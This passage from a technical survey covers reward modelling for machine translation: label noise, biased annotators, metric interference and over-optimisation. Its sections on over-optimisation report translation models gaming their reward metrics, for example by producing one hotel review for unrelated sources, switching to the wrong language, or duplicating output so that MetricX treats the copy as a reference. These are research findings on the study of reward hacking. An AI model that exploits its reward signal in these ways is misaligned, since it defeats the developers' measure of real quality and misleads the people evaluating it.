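Averaged over random labelling errors, the corrected loss equals the loss that correct labels would have given, so with enough data the learned reward difference returns to 2.20. The correction can't restore the information lost to the errors, so for close pairs a thousand labels with 20% errors are still worth about 360 correct ones. The minus sign in the corrected loss also causes a problem with small datasets, because a model that memorises a pair can make the loss fall without limit.

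A safer version leaves the loss in its usual form and changes the predicted probability:

loss = −ln(e + (1 − 2e) × σ(difference))

If the model scores A three points above B and the label favours B, the ordinary loss has a slope of 0.95, while this loss has a slope of 0.12. Training therefore largely ignores labels that contradict a confident prediction. Overestimating e is risky with either correction. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, an observed preference of 82% implies a true preference of 103%, so the score difference grows without limit. Underestimating e only leaves some of the shrinkage uncorrected.

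An annotator model uses a separate error rate, e, for each person. When several people judge the same pair, the best weight for each vote is ln((1 − e) ÷ e), which is 2.20 for someone with 10% errors and 0.85 for someone with 30%. One annotator with 10% errors therefore outweighs two with 30%. An unweighted majority vote of these three is wrong 13% of the time, so following the most accurate annotator alone would be better. Translation data give some support for weighting votes, since weighting Mechanical Turk workers by reliability brought Callison-Burch's combined rankings closer to the experts'. But that experiment measured only the labels and did not test a reward model trained on them.

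### Filtering out suspicious labels

Filtering out labels that look wrong also removes some that are right. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) reversed 20% of the labels in a chat dataset. Given one reversed and one untouched pair, their detection method rated the reversed pair as more likely to be mislabelled 73% of the time. A filter of about that accuracy might catch half the wrong labels while discarding a fifth of the right ones. From 1,000 labels, 200 of them wrong, it would keep 640 right and 100 wrong. These are worth about 390 correct labels, compared with 360 before filtering, a small gain for the effort.

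Even this estimate may be optimistic, because the correct labels that a filter discards are often the unusual ones the model could learn the most from. In the 800-translation study, filtering out whole annotators raised agreement but hardly changed the learned rewards.

Cho and colleagues reverse suspicious labels instead of discarding them, and treat some pairs as ties. In one comparison across four test sets, removing the reversal step lowered the method's average win rate against ordinary DPO from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie step lowered it only to 57.6%. They also found signs that the tie weights reflect human disagreement. On a separate dataset, the average weight was 0.081 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous and 0.100 for pairs that most of them considered tied, a small difference.

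### Results from 2026

The table shows two comparisons in which researchers reversed 30% of the training labels. Qu and colleagues scored each method against ordinary DPO. A score of 1 means as many wins as losses, and 2 means winning every time. Zhu, Wei and colleagues report the percentage of comparisons won, as judged by GPT.

| | Qu: summaries | Qu: dialogue | Zhu, Wei: Llama 2 (7B) | Zhu, Wei: Qwen3 (4B) |
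|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| Soft labels | 0.76 | 0.79 | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| Noise-corrected loss | 1.41 | 1.33 | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| Filtering, two methods | – | – | 60.7% and 64.8% | 48.7% and 53.8% |
| The paper's own method | 1.53 | 1.61 | 67.6% | 53.6% |

The noise-corrected loss beat ordinary training in all four columns. Soft labels did clearly worse than ordinary training in one paper and somewhat better in the other, so their value seems to depend on experimental details. Each paper's own method did best in three of the four columns and nearly tied for first in the fourth, but researchers usually tune their own method most carefully.

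Both methods assign weights, Qu's to whole pairs and the other to individual tokens. These weights become less useful as labelling errors become more common. On the summaries, Qu and colleagues' method gave untouched pairs an average weight of 0.72 and reversed pairs 0.33 when 20% of labels were wrong. At 40%, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41 on the summaries and almost equal on the dialogues.

These experiments all train a language model directly. Pan and colleagues instead trained reward models, although on labels for single responses rather than pairs. Their method, SelectiveRM, drops labels that conflict with those of similar texts. On a safety dataset with artificial labelling errors, it reduced the mean squared error on clean test labels from 0.089 to 0.057, while a standard loss correction reduced it only to 0.083. Language models trained with GRPO using its scores as rewards were also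 slightly safer. But a dataset of a few hundred translations may not contain enough similar texts for the method to compare.

Small datasets are also a problem for PLC-DPO. It starts with ordinary training and corrects labels only once its own predictions become informative. Cho and colleagues say that it therefore falls back to ordinary DPO when data is extremely scarce. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the method helps least in the projects where errors do the most harm.

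None of these four papers tested its method on translation. They used summaries, general chat and safety data, and Qu's experiments used translation only to reword prompts, by translating them from English to Chinese and back. The existing WMT ratings would allow a direct test. Researchers could reverse 20% of the labels in ReMedy's training pairs, once at random and once mainly on close pairs, and train with each loss on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 pairs. Accuracy on test pairs with unaltered labels would show whether any correction works better than collecting more labels.

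## What biased labels do when a translation system is trained on them

Adding more data partly averages out random labelling errors, but not consistent ones. If most annotators favour some property other than translation quality, the reward model learns to give higher scores to translations with that property. A translation system trained on those scores then produces translations with more of it, which often makes them worse.

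### Why more labels don't cure a bias

Suppose a leaflet says that a medicine is safe for adults unless they have kidney disease. Translation A keeps the warning but reads awkwardly, while B reads well but omits the warning. Careful bilingual annotators would choose A 80% of the time. The project's annotators pay little attention to the source and choose B 70% of the time.

With five labels, there is still a 16% chance that the majority favours A. With 25 labels the chance is below 2%, and with 101 it is about one in 75,000. In the learned scores, careful labels would put A ahead by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39, while the biased labels put B ahead by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. Collecting more biased labels only makes this wrong value more certain.

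| Labels | B's estimated lead over A (95% range) |
|---|---|
| 25 | −0.01 to 1.70 |
| 100 | 0.42 to 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 to 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 to 0.89 |

If the same annotators also label the test pairs, a reward model that always scores the fluent but incomplete translation higher will be 70% accurate on pairs like this one, while a model that always scores the complete translation higher will be 30% accurate.

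Changing who labels the pairs does help. A would rank first if careful bilinguals supplied more than 40% of the labels, regardless of the total number.

### Accidental links in small datasets

A small dataset can mislead a model even if every label is right. Suppose translation length has nothing to do with quality. Among 50 pairs, there is about a 20% chance that either the longer or the shorter translation wins at least 60% of the time. Among 200 pairs, the chance is 0.6%. A model can also pick up on other features, such as commas, formal pronouns or rare words. If 20 features unrelated to quality each have a 20% chance of seeming linked to it in 50 pairs, about four of them will, on average.

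Collecting more labels removes an accidental link between length and preference only if the new pairs are varied. If most of the good translations come from one system that happens to write short sentences, the link will remain even in 50,000 pairs. A developer can check for this before training by counting how often the longer translation wins, overall and for each system.

### Length

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, tested six metrics that score translations without a reference. They took error-free translations from English into ten languages and joined up to five consecutive segments into longer passages. All six metrics gave the five-segment passages lower scores than single segments. For Google's MetricX-24, the drop was 4 to 8 points out of 100, equal to the deduction for one or two minor errors.

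The cause is probably the mix of training examples, not that annotators disliked long translations. Long passages are more likely to contain an error, so MetricX had few long, error-free examples to learn from. Larger versions of MetricX had the same problem. Training MetricX to predict errors per unit of length reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments.

This penalty matters most when a developer compares scores across sources. A second experiment is more relevant to ranking translations of the same source. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations that differed in length but were judged equal in quality by two professional annotators. An unbiased metric would choose the shorter translation half the time.

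| Shorter translation preferred (%) | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4 | 51.9 |
| COMETKiwi | 50.4 | 60.4 |
| xCOMET | 52.4 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 40.6 | 42.2 |

Each figure has a margin of error of a little over 3 points, so only some of these preferences are clear. Not all of them are for shorter translations, as Gemini favours longer ones. The experiment measured bias only in the metrics. Annotators agree less on long segments, but that doesn't mean they favour short ones.

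### Fluency over accuracy

*Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot survey of trust in machine translation, provides some evidence that people overvalue fluency. Its participants reacted more strongly to fluency errors than to errors in meaning. However, they were ordinary users reporting how much they trusted a translation, not annotators comparing two translations with the source.

Learned metrics mostly favour accuracy over fluency. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) split the errors in WMT's MQM data into accuracy and fluency errors and ranked the translation systems on each. The two rankings differed on 26% to 33% of system pairs. In those cases, COMET-22 ranked the more accurate system higher 67% of the time, COMETKiwi 72% and MetricX-24 64%. The full human MQM score did so 86% of the time. The metrics might therefore give fluency more weight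 than the annotators did, but random errors in a metric would also move its figure towards 50%.

The same study shows how a reward model that can't detect mistranslations might pass an ordinary test. Shayegh and colleagues trained a metric called FluencyX, which takes only the translation as input. When one system was both more accurate and more fluent, FluencyX picked it 84% of the time. When one system was more accurate and the other more fluent, it picked the more accurate one only 22% of the time. A test for fluency bias therefore needs pairs in which the more fluent translation is less accurate.

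Learned metrics can do well on such tests. Tan and Monz report results for ReMedy on ACES, a collection of translation errors covering 146 language pairs. Their results imply that the largest ReMedy model scored a correct translation above one with an omission about 93% of the time with references and about 90% of the time without them. A model trained on labels like those for the medicine leaflet might do much worse.

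### Literalness and resemblance to references

The evidence that people favour literal translations comes mainly from the crowd workers in WMT 2020, who ranked a heavily reworded human translation lower than professionals did. Language models may have a similar preference even before reward-model training. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) reports that most of the language models it tested usually preferred machine-translated Swedish sentences to human alternatives. In one comparison, the best model chose the human version only 58% of the time. In part of the data, sentence length also favoured the machine-like versions, so literalness may not explain every result.

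Translation systems can become too literal even without a reward model. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) attributes the problem to supervised training, in which a system learns to copy example translations. A reward model that favours literal wording would then strengthen an existing tendency.

In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers usually preferred the human translation when they clearly agreed, but every metric gave machine translations a higher average score. COMETKiwi gave them 0.760, against 0.722 for the human versions, and its scores correlated at −0.32 with readers' judgements. Using it as a reward could therefore make literary translations worse for readers. The comparison doesn't show why the metrics scored machine translations higher. The reason could be literal wording, or a resemblance to the machine translations the metrics were trained on.

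Annotators who compare translations with a reference may prefer wording close to it, and BLEU favors such wording by design. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this preference by training two versions of an English–Chinese system, one with a reward model that learned only from preference pairs and the other with a reward model that also learned to predict BLEU. After three rounds, the version trained with the BLEU component scored 39.4 on BLEU, compared with 30.1 for the other, but their COMETKiwi scores differed by only 0.7 points. Most of the measured difference was therefore in how closely the wording matched the references.

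### How training finds high-scoring mistakes

Reinforcement learning can turn a rare scoring mistake into a common translation error. Suppose a system occasionally produces a fluent sentence unrelated to the source, and the reward model gives it a score of 6, while a good translation gets 2 and a mediocre one gets 1.

In GRPO, a group might contain two good translations, one mediocre translation and the unrelated sentence. Subtracting the average reward of 2.75 and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.39 for each good translation, −0.91 for the mediocre one and +1.69 for the unrelated sentence. Training therefore makes the unrelated sentence more likely and both good translations less likely. The next batch contains more such sentences, including new variations, and the highest-scoring variations then become more common too. No annotator has judged these outputs, so nothing corrects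 their scores.

Most training algorithms also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting system. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible balance between reward and penalty is:

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the result if the true quality of the three outputs is 2, 1 and −5, in which case the reward model is wrong only about the unrelated sentence.

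| | Good | Mediocre | Unrelated | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 1.61 | 1.59 |
| β = 2 | 70.6% | 28.5% | 0.9% | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| β = 1 | 74.9% | 18.3% | 6.8% | 2.09 | 1.34 |
| β = 0.5 | 16.5% | 1.5% | 82.0% | 5.27 | −3.76 |

As the penalty weakens, the reward keeps rising, but quality improves slightly and then collapses. This is over-optimisation.

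Biases in the reward model's scores are easier to exploit than random errors. The translation system gains little if the reward model overrates a wrong translation of a single sentence. But if the reward model generally overrates translations that omit content, the system can raise its reward on almost every sentence by leaving out whatever is hard to translate.

### A translation that scores well for any source

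*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of collapse in practice. The researchers first trained translation systems on human translations, then continued with minimum risk training, which works much like reinforcement learning. A metric supplied the reward for each of 12 candidate translations per sentence.

When trained with BLEURT as the metric, the English–German system began to translate unrelated sentences as praise for a hotel's location and helpful staff. It produced one version of this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical version for another 386, together 36% of the test set. BLEURT scores rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero.

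BLEURT compares a translation with a reference and doesn't use the source. The hotel review had nothing in common with the references, so it should have scored badly, but it scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation system's training data, which made such sentences easy for it to produce. They suggest that BLEURT's training data had a similar imbalance.

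BLEURT did not cause a collapse in every language pair. When the researchers used it to train systems to translate into English, scores on the other neural metrics generally rose too. BARTScore, which scores a text by its probability, also led to a collapse, and one German–English system produced long strings of "Mallorca!" Training with COMET was more stable, though BLEU fell by 15% for English–German. These failures came from flaws in the metrics, and the researchers did not trace them to biased human labels.

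### Using one metric for training and evaluation

A collapse into hotel reviews is easy to spot, but smaller distortions are harder to notice if a developer evaluates a system with the same metric used to build it. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this reuse "metric interference" and studies it in two settings that don't involve reinforcement learning.

In one experiment, different metrics selected the training data, and each metric favoured the system trained on its own selection. In a second experiment, metrics chose among 20 candidate translations by minimum Bayes risk decoding. With COMET as the metric, English–Chinese scores rose from 87.2 to 88.4 on COMET and also rose on related metrics such as xCOMET and COMETKiwi, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2.

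Human judgements are stronger evidence than a fall in BLEU. At WMT 2024, a system that used COMET in this way came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation.

Developers often try to avoid the problem by evaluating with a different metric. Pombal and colleagues argue that this isn't enough if the two metrics were trained on similar data, because they may make the same mistakes. Their alternative, MintAdjust, estimates the score COMET would have given a translation if COMET had not been used to choose it. It uses translations that COMET did not influence to learn how COMET's scores usually relate to those of several other metrics.

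MintAdjust made little difference overall. On a measure of agreement with human rankings of systems, it scored 0.828, the same as unadjusted COMET. Among high-quality systems, it scored 0.685, compared with 0.678 for unadjusted COMET. Results improved when MintAdjust used a better set of metrics, but those metrics might still share COMET's biases.

### ReMedy's test on a translation system

Tan and Monz tried to avoid metric interference when they tested ReMedy as a source of training preferences. Each source in their training data had three translations: a human reference and the outputs of GPT-4 and ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. They scored these with ReMedy and trained ALMA on the resulting preferences. For comparison, they did the same with xCOMET.

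| Test set and metric | Trained with xCOMET | Trained with ReMedy |
|---|---|---|
| WMT 2022: BLEU | 28.6 | 29.8 |
| WMT 2022: COMET-22 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| WMT 2022: COMETKiwi | 81.9 | 82.3 |
| WMT 2022: xCOMET | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| WMT 2023: BLEU | 28.0 | 29.4 |
| WMT 2023: COMET-22 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| WMT 2023: COMETKiwi | 76.9 | 77.1 |
| WMT 2023: xCOMET | 88.1 | 88.2 |

The system trained with ReMedy scored slightly higher on xCOMET than the system trained with xCOMET's own scores. This counts in ReMedy's favour, because metric interference would normally produce the opposite result. But the gains on neural metrics are small, and there was no human evaluation. BLEU rose more, which could mean that the translations were better, or that ReMedy chose the human references more often and the system learned to imitate their wording.

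The training translations in this test were also fixed in advance, so the system had little opportunity to exploit ReMedy's mistakes. ReMedy could work well in this test and still be a poor reward for reinforcement learning.

### Over-optimisation in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues encountered over-optimisation while training a system to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. Their reward model learned from pairs that always ranked GPT-4o's translation above one from Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. The reward model reached 99.5% accuracy, and the reward rose steadily during reinforcement learning, but the system began adding content that wasn't in the source. In GPT-4o's evaluations, the gap between the system's translations and GPT-4o's narrowed at first and then widened.

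The high accuracy was misleading because the test was easy. The reward model may only have needed to recognise the styles of GPT-4o and Qwen to tell their translations apart. It had no examples of the invented content that appeared later in training.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, report a more severe case. They trained LLaMAX, a model that translates between about a hundred languages, with the reference-free version of MetricX-24 as the reward. During training, the share of its translations that were in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. In one example, MetricX gave a high score to a Korean translation when the instruction was to translate into Chinese.

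The average translation also shrank from 83 tokens to 40, while the references averaged 62. Nearly all the output was in the wrong language, and token counts vary by language, so the shorter length doesn't necessarily mean that the system omitted content.

Testing the reward model before training the translation system could have given a warning. Tan and Monz's results imply that COMETKiwi scored the correct translation higher in only about 32% of the ACES examples where the alternative was in the wrong language. The largest ReMedy model did so in about 52% without reference translations, close to chance, and 66% with them.

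A much smaller model exploited a different weakness in MetricX, which can score a translation with or without a reference and takes its input as a single piece of text either way. The model learned to write its translation twice in every output, so that MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first.

Liu and colleagues then changed the reward so that any translation in the wrong language got the lowest possible score, and the others got extra points if their words matched the source words in meaning. The share of output in the wrong language fell to 4.4%, and the average length fell to 65 tokens. Human annotators preferred the new system for 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese translations and the original LLaMAX for 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

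The extra points for matching words could introduce their own bias, because a literal translation usually matches more words than a free one. The new system did better overall in the human comparison, but its output could still be more literal.

### Penalties for drifting

A penalty for drifting from the starting system requires few extra resources and can keep rare nonsense from becoming common, as in the example with β = 2. But it also limits useful changes, and it has to be strong enough. The subtitle system and LLaMAX both went wrong despite having such a penalty.

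It is also less effective against errors that the starting system already makes often. Suppose the system leaves out the warning about kidney disease in 10% of its translations, and the reward model scores translations without the warning 0.85 higher than those with it. The share of translations that omit the warning would rise to 21% with β = 1 and to 89% with β = 0.2.

Another way to limit drift is to keep training on human translations at the same time. When Yan and colleagues gave this part of the training 40% or 60% of the weight, training with BLEURT no longer caused a collapse. The method requires reliable translations, which low-resource languages may not have.

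### Several reward models

Using several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each give a good translation a score of 2. If one model gives an unrelated sentence 6 and the other gives it −5, its average is 0.5 and the good translation ranks higher. If the second model gives the unrelated sentence 3 instead, its average is 4.5 and it ranks above the good translation. Taking the lower of the two scores is stricter than averaging them, but it also fails if both models overrate the same output.

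Yan and colleagues combined BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, which compares word vectors. In both cases the repeated hotel reviews disappeared, and scores on other neural metrics rose. They did not confirm the improvement with human judgements.

A second neural metric might not have helped LLaMAX, because xCOMET also missed the obvious error and gave the Korean translation 97.9 out of 100. A simple language-identification program worked better. Reward models trained on the same biased labels will likewise share the labels' bias, even if they start from different language models.

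### Fresh labels on new outputs

Labels on the system's latest translations can teach the reward model about errors that didn't exist when the first annotators worked. Li and colleagues retrained their reward model on new outputs after each round. The average accuracy rating that GPT-4o gave the subtitle translations rose from 2.69 after the first round to 3.28 after the second, but fell to 3.06 after the third. A system trained only on GPT-4o's translations scored 2.97.

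These figures depend heavily on GPT-4o, which provided the preferred translations, judged the results and scored its own translations 3.99. The new pairs had no human labels because the researchers assumed GPT-4o's translation was always better. If the system's translation was better, the reward model still learned to score it lower, whereas human annotators could have marked it as the winner.

A small project can do at least some of this checking. If 5% of the system's outputs contain a new kind of error, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample has to be about 300 to have the same chance of catching an error that occurs in 1% of outputs. Also checking the outputs with the highest rewards will often reveal problems sooner, since training encourages these translations most.

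### Independent human evaluation

The other safeguards can all fail without any change in the automatic scores. Bilingual evaluators have to compare the system's translations with the starting system's to find out whether it has improved, seeing them in random order and without knowing which is which. These evaluators should not be the annotators who labelled the training pairs, because annotators who preferred the leaflet without the warning would probably also prefer a system that had learned to leave it out.

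It also helps to evaluate versions saved at several points in training. In the subtitle experiment, GPT-4o's ratings suggested that quality peaked while the reward was still rising, so the best version was probably not the last one.

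## Substitutes for human rankings where qualified annotators are few

For a small language, a project may find only a handful of people who can compare translations. Lu and colleagues assigned three annotators to rate translations in each of five Southeast Asian languages but had only ten people, so some must have covered more than one language. A team that size can't label tens of thousands of preference pairs. Researchers have therefore taken preferences from existing human translations, automatic metrics, old corrections to translations and language models. Each of these sources relies on an assumption that can be wrong, and checking it requires speakers of the language.

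### Learning from book translations

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model without human rankings. They assumed that a professional's translation of a passage from a book is better than a machine translation of it, so each passage gives a preference pair with the human version preferred.

One source of training data was books published in both English and Chinese, with the two versions matched chapter by chapter and paragraph by paragraph. Matching paragraphs takes less language skill than judging translations, and software can help with it. The books supplied 60,000 training samples, and a collection of human-translated academic texts and novels supplied another 30,000.

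The translation system was trained on a third of this data. It was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had already been trained on over 200 billion extra tokens of Chinese. The system then translated the other two thirds, and its outputs became the rejected translation in each pair. The reward model started as a copy of the translation system and was trained on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Reinforcement learning then trained the translation system to increase the reward, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

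The table compares the trained system with its starting point on translation between Chinese and English. The human evaluators were bilingual native speakers.

| Evaluator and test set | Trained system better | Tie | Starting system better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, WMT 2023 | 61.5% | 4.7% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4, FLORES-200 | 50.3% | 8.0% | 41.7% |
| People, WMT 2023 | 38.0% | 30.0% | 32.0% |
| People, FLORES-200 | 56.0% | 18.0% | 26.0% |

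All four comparisons favour the trained system, but the GPT-4 and human evaluations differ on where it improved most. Its lead was 28 points on WMT and 9 on FLORES-200 in the GPT-4 evaluations, and 6 and 30 in the human ones. If each human evaluation covered 100 translations, the 30-point lead on FLORES-200 would be clear, but the 6-point lead on WMT could easily be due to chance.

A reward model that learns from books may also come to prefer a bookish style. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a report by some of the same researchers, shows samples from several stages of training an English–Chinese system. One source sentence describes a prominent, well-to-do family in a Midwestern city. The system's translation left out the family's standing before reinforcement learning and included it after 500 steps. After 1,000 steps, the translation was in classical Chinese and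 described the family as only upper-middling. The report presents these samples as examples of successful training, but few readers of a modern text would want it translated into classical Chinese.

### The reward model's own command of the language

Xu and colleagues repeated the English–Chinese experiment with the original Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English. This time the trained system did much worse against the system it started from, which the human evaluators preferred.

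The result is surprising because the weaker system's translations were further from the professionals', so the pairs should have been easier to learn from. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward model was too weak in Chinese to detect what made the human versions better. It may have relied on superficial signs of machine translation, as the reward model in the subtitle experiment probably did.

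However, changing the base model changed both the reward model and the translation system, and the weaker system might have gained less even from a good reward. Training the weaker system with the stronger reward model would have separated the two effects.

The paper's introduction also claims that reward models with strong language skills are more resistant to noise in the data. The experiments don't vary the amount of noise, so this remains a conjecture.

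Human translations can replace rankings, but they can't replace the text from which a pretrained model learns a language. This is a serious limitation for small languages, because those with few annotators often have little of that text too.

### Where human translations were no better

Xu and colleagues next tried the method on United Nations documents, translated from English into five languages. They scored the human and machine versions with COMETKiwi. The human translation scored higher in only 50% of French cases and 54% of Spanish ones.

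If those scores are right, the rule "the human version is better" gives the wrong label for 46% of the Spanish pairs. If the errors were random, a project would need about 156 times as many labels as it would without errors, and for French no number of labels would be enough. Official documents use plain, repetitive language that a system can learn to translate well. Professional translators have sometimes preferred machine output for news too, as they did for 21% of the sources in MAPLE.

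But COMETKiwi may have scored the human translations too low, as it did with literary texts. Xu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to check the United Nations pairs, so the metric may partly explain the failure.

They first tried dropping the half of the data with the smallest score differences. In the French and Spanish pairs that remained, nearly half the machine translations still scored higher than the human ones. They then gave up the assumption that the human translation was better and used COMETKiwi's scores to choose the better translation in each pair. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the trained system and how often it preferred the starting system, on English sentences from WMT 2023.

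| Trained vs starting system (%) | French | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 54 vs 42 | 51 vs 39 | 52 vs 45 | 63 vs 33 | 55 vs 45 |
| GPT-4 | 43 vs 51 | 44 vs 43 | 49 vs 46 | 55 vs 40 | 53 vs 45 |

Training raised COMETKiwi scores in every language, but GPT-4's evaluations favoured the starting system for French and showed little change for Spanish and Russian. The results on FLORES-200 follow the same pattern. Because COMETKiwi also labelled the training pairs, its scores show only that the system learned to produce translations that COMETKiwi scores highly. GPT-4's evaluations are more independent, but the study has no human evaluation of these five systems.

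The Chinese and Arabic systems improved according to both evaluators. Xu and colleagues attribute the Arabic improvement to larger quality differences within the training pairs, which made the preferences easier to learn.

### Transfer from other languages

A project without good preference data in its language might use data from another. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a system on one translation direction and tested it on the others. The table gives GPT-4's preferences.

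| Trained vs starting system (%) | French | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on English–Chinese | 54 vs 44 | 49 vs 45 | 56 vs 42 | – | 56 vs 36 |
| Trained on English–Arabic | 51 vs 46 | 46 vs 47 | 53 vs 46 | 49 vs 49 | – |

Training on Chinese helped in all four other languages, and COMETKiwi's scores support this. Training on Arabic helped in French and Russian but not Spanish. It may have worsened results in Chinese, where GPT-4's judgments showed no difference but COMETKiwi's scores favored the starting system by 58% to 42%.

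For French, training on Chinese preferences seems to have worked better than training on French pairs labelled by COMETKiwi. The system trained on Chinese won its GPT-4 comparison by 10 points, whereas the one trained on French had lost its comparison by 8. The two comparisons may not use the same test sentences, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. Clear preferences in another language may therefore be more useful than doubtful ones in the target language.

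All five target languages have plenty of text, and the base model already had some ability in each. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether preferences learned from Chinese would improve translation into a language with little text, such as Wolof. A project could test this with little annotation, because reusing those preferences needs no new training labels, only a human comparison at the end.

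### Five other substitutes

Other methods make different assumptions and need different resources.

| Source of the preference or reward | Assumption | What a project needs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic metric | The metric ranks translations in this language as people would | A metric that works for the language |
| Old corrections | A corrected translation is better than the original | Records of past editing |
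| Language model as judge | The judge understands both texts | A model that reads the language |
| Round-trip translation | A good translation can be turned back into the source | A system that translates in both directions |
| Similarity to a reference | A translation close in meaning to the reference is good | Human translations and a way to measure meaning |

The quickest substitute is a metric. Several systems translate each source, the metric scores the translations, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a preference pair. But the reward model also learns the metric's consistent mistakes, as the French result suggests. In the check of 200 English–Spanish pairs described earlier, annotators agreed with the metrics on only 63% of the pairs that weren't tied.

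Many small languages also have no trustworthy metric. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) covers six languages but reports COMET scores only for translation into Russian. It avoids such metrics for the rest because many of the languages have no reliable scoring model.

#### Old corrections

Translation companies often pay people to correct machine output, and each correction gives a preference pair without further work. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) used such records at Amazon. But the editors had corrected the output of an older system. The current system may already translate better than their corrected translations, so training it to imitate them could make it worse.

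DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Suppose both translations start with a reward of 0. Raising the corrected one to 1 gives a loss of 0.31, and so does lowering the corrected one to −1 and the original to −2. StalePO replaces the DPO loss with:

preference loss = σ(r_corrected) − σ(r_corrected − r_original)

This is 0 at the start of training. It stays at 0 in the first case (0.73 − 0.73) and falls to −0.46 in the second (0.27 − 0.73). Training therefore tends to make both old translations less likely, especially the uncorrected one. Two further parts of the method keep the system's own earlier translation from becoming less likely and limit how much the system's predictions change at each word.

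Dhaipule and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 24,000 English–Hindi corrections filtered for conversational style and punctuation. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked each translation for seven kinds of problem. The share of translations that passed all seven checks rose by 14.9 percentage points, but fell by 0.4 points with ordinary DPO. The method limits word-level changes, and without that limit the gain was 7.4 points. For English–Turkish, with 10,000 unfiltered corrections, the full method gained 4.6 points.

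Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points, close to the automatic figure. The results for individual categories matched less well, with the professionals finding a 37.3-point improvement in fluency where Claude reported 16.5. Both found that accuracy got worse, by 3.5 points according to the professionals and 5.4 according to Claude. The system had mostly learned style because most of the selected corrections were about style.

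StalePO trains the translation system directly. The same pairs could train a separate reward model, but it would learn mainly to recognise the old system's mistakes, which the new system may no longer make. A language with few translators is also unlikely to have thousands of existing corrections.

#### Language models as judges

A language model that writes a language badly may still be able to judge text written in it. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) tested this for Norwegian, which has about five million speakers. The task was answering questions and requests, not translation.

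A model that had learned fluent Norwegian from a large amount of native text wrote eight answers to each prompt, and another model, Mistral Nemo, graded them with a good English answer for reference. Reinforcement learning then favoured the answers with the highest grades. Five native speakers compared 300 pairs of answers for fluency. With ties counted as half a win, the trained model won 91.8% of its comparisons with Mistral Nemo, which had graded its answers, and 67.5% of those with a model trained on machine-translated answers.

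Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight different judges. On an automatic fluency scale, the judges scored from 39 to 84 out of 100, yet every trained model scored between 92 and 94. This is probably because each model learned only from its own answers, which were fluent from the start, so it could not pick up bad Norwegian from the judge.

This is encouraging for fluency but not necessarily for accuracy. A judge that misinterprets a Norwegian word will reward translations that misuse it, even if the system is fluent. The method also requires a base model that already writes the language well, and many small languages don't have one.

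#### Round-trip translation

Attia and Fikri needed only English text and an existing system, Meta's NLLB, which translates between about 200 languages. Their round-trip reward was like Seed-X's, and they measured overlap with the original English using BLEU and chrF++, which counts shared character sequences as well as words.

Training the 600-million-parameter model with the round-trip reward improved translation from English into all six languages. The average chrF++ score against human references rose from 33.5 to 36.5. The score for Dyula, a West African language, rose from 18.0 to 22.5, while Bhojpuri gained less than a point. The usual alternative, back-translation, translates text in the target language into English and trains on the resulting pairs. It averaged 36.2. With a model twice the size, back-translation scored slightly higher than the round-trip reward, at 38.4 against 38.2.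 The round-trip reward is therefore most useful when a project has almost no text in the target language.

A bad translation can still earn a high round-trip reward. The reward would be perfect if the system copied the English sentence, or if it used a wrong word consistently in both directions. Attia and Fikri checked for nonsense by measuring how probable the translations were according to separate models of each language. The scores rose for five languages and fell very slightly for Bhojpuri. Mistakes remained. In one Friulian example, a phrase about keeping dog treats at hand became one about holding the dogs' bells.

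When Attia and Fikri replaced the overlap score with BLEURT, the Central Aymara system soon learned to raise BLEURT while its translations collapsed, another case of over-optimisation. The overlap score was crude but safer, because it is hard to raise without recovering the words of the source. No speakers of the six languages evaluated the results.

#### Similarity to a reference

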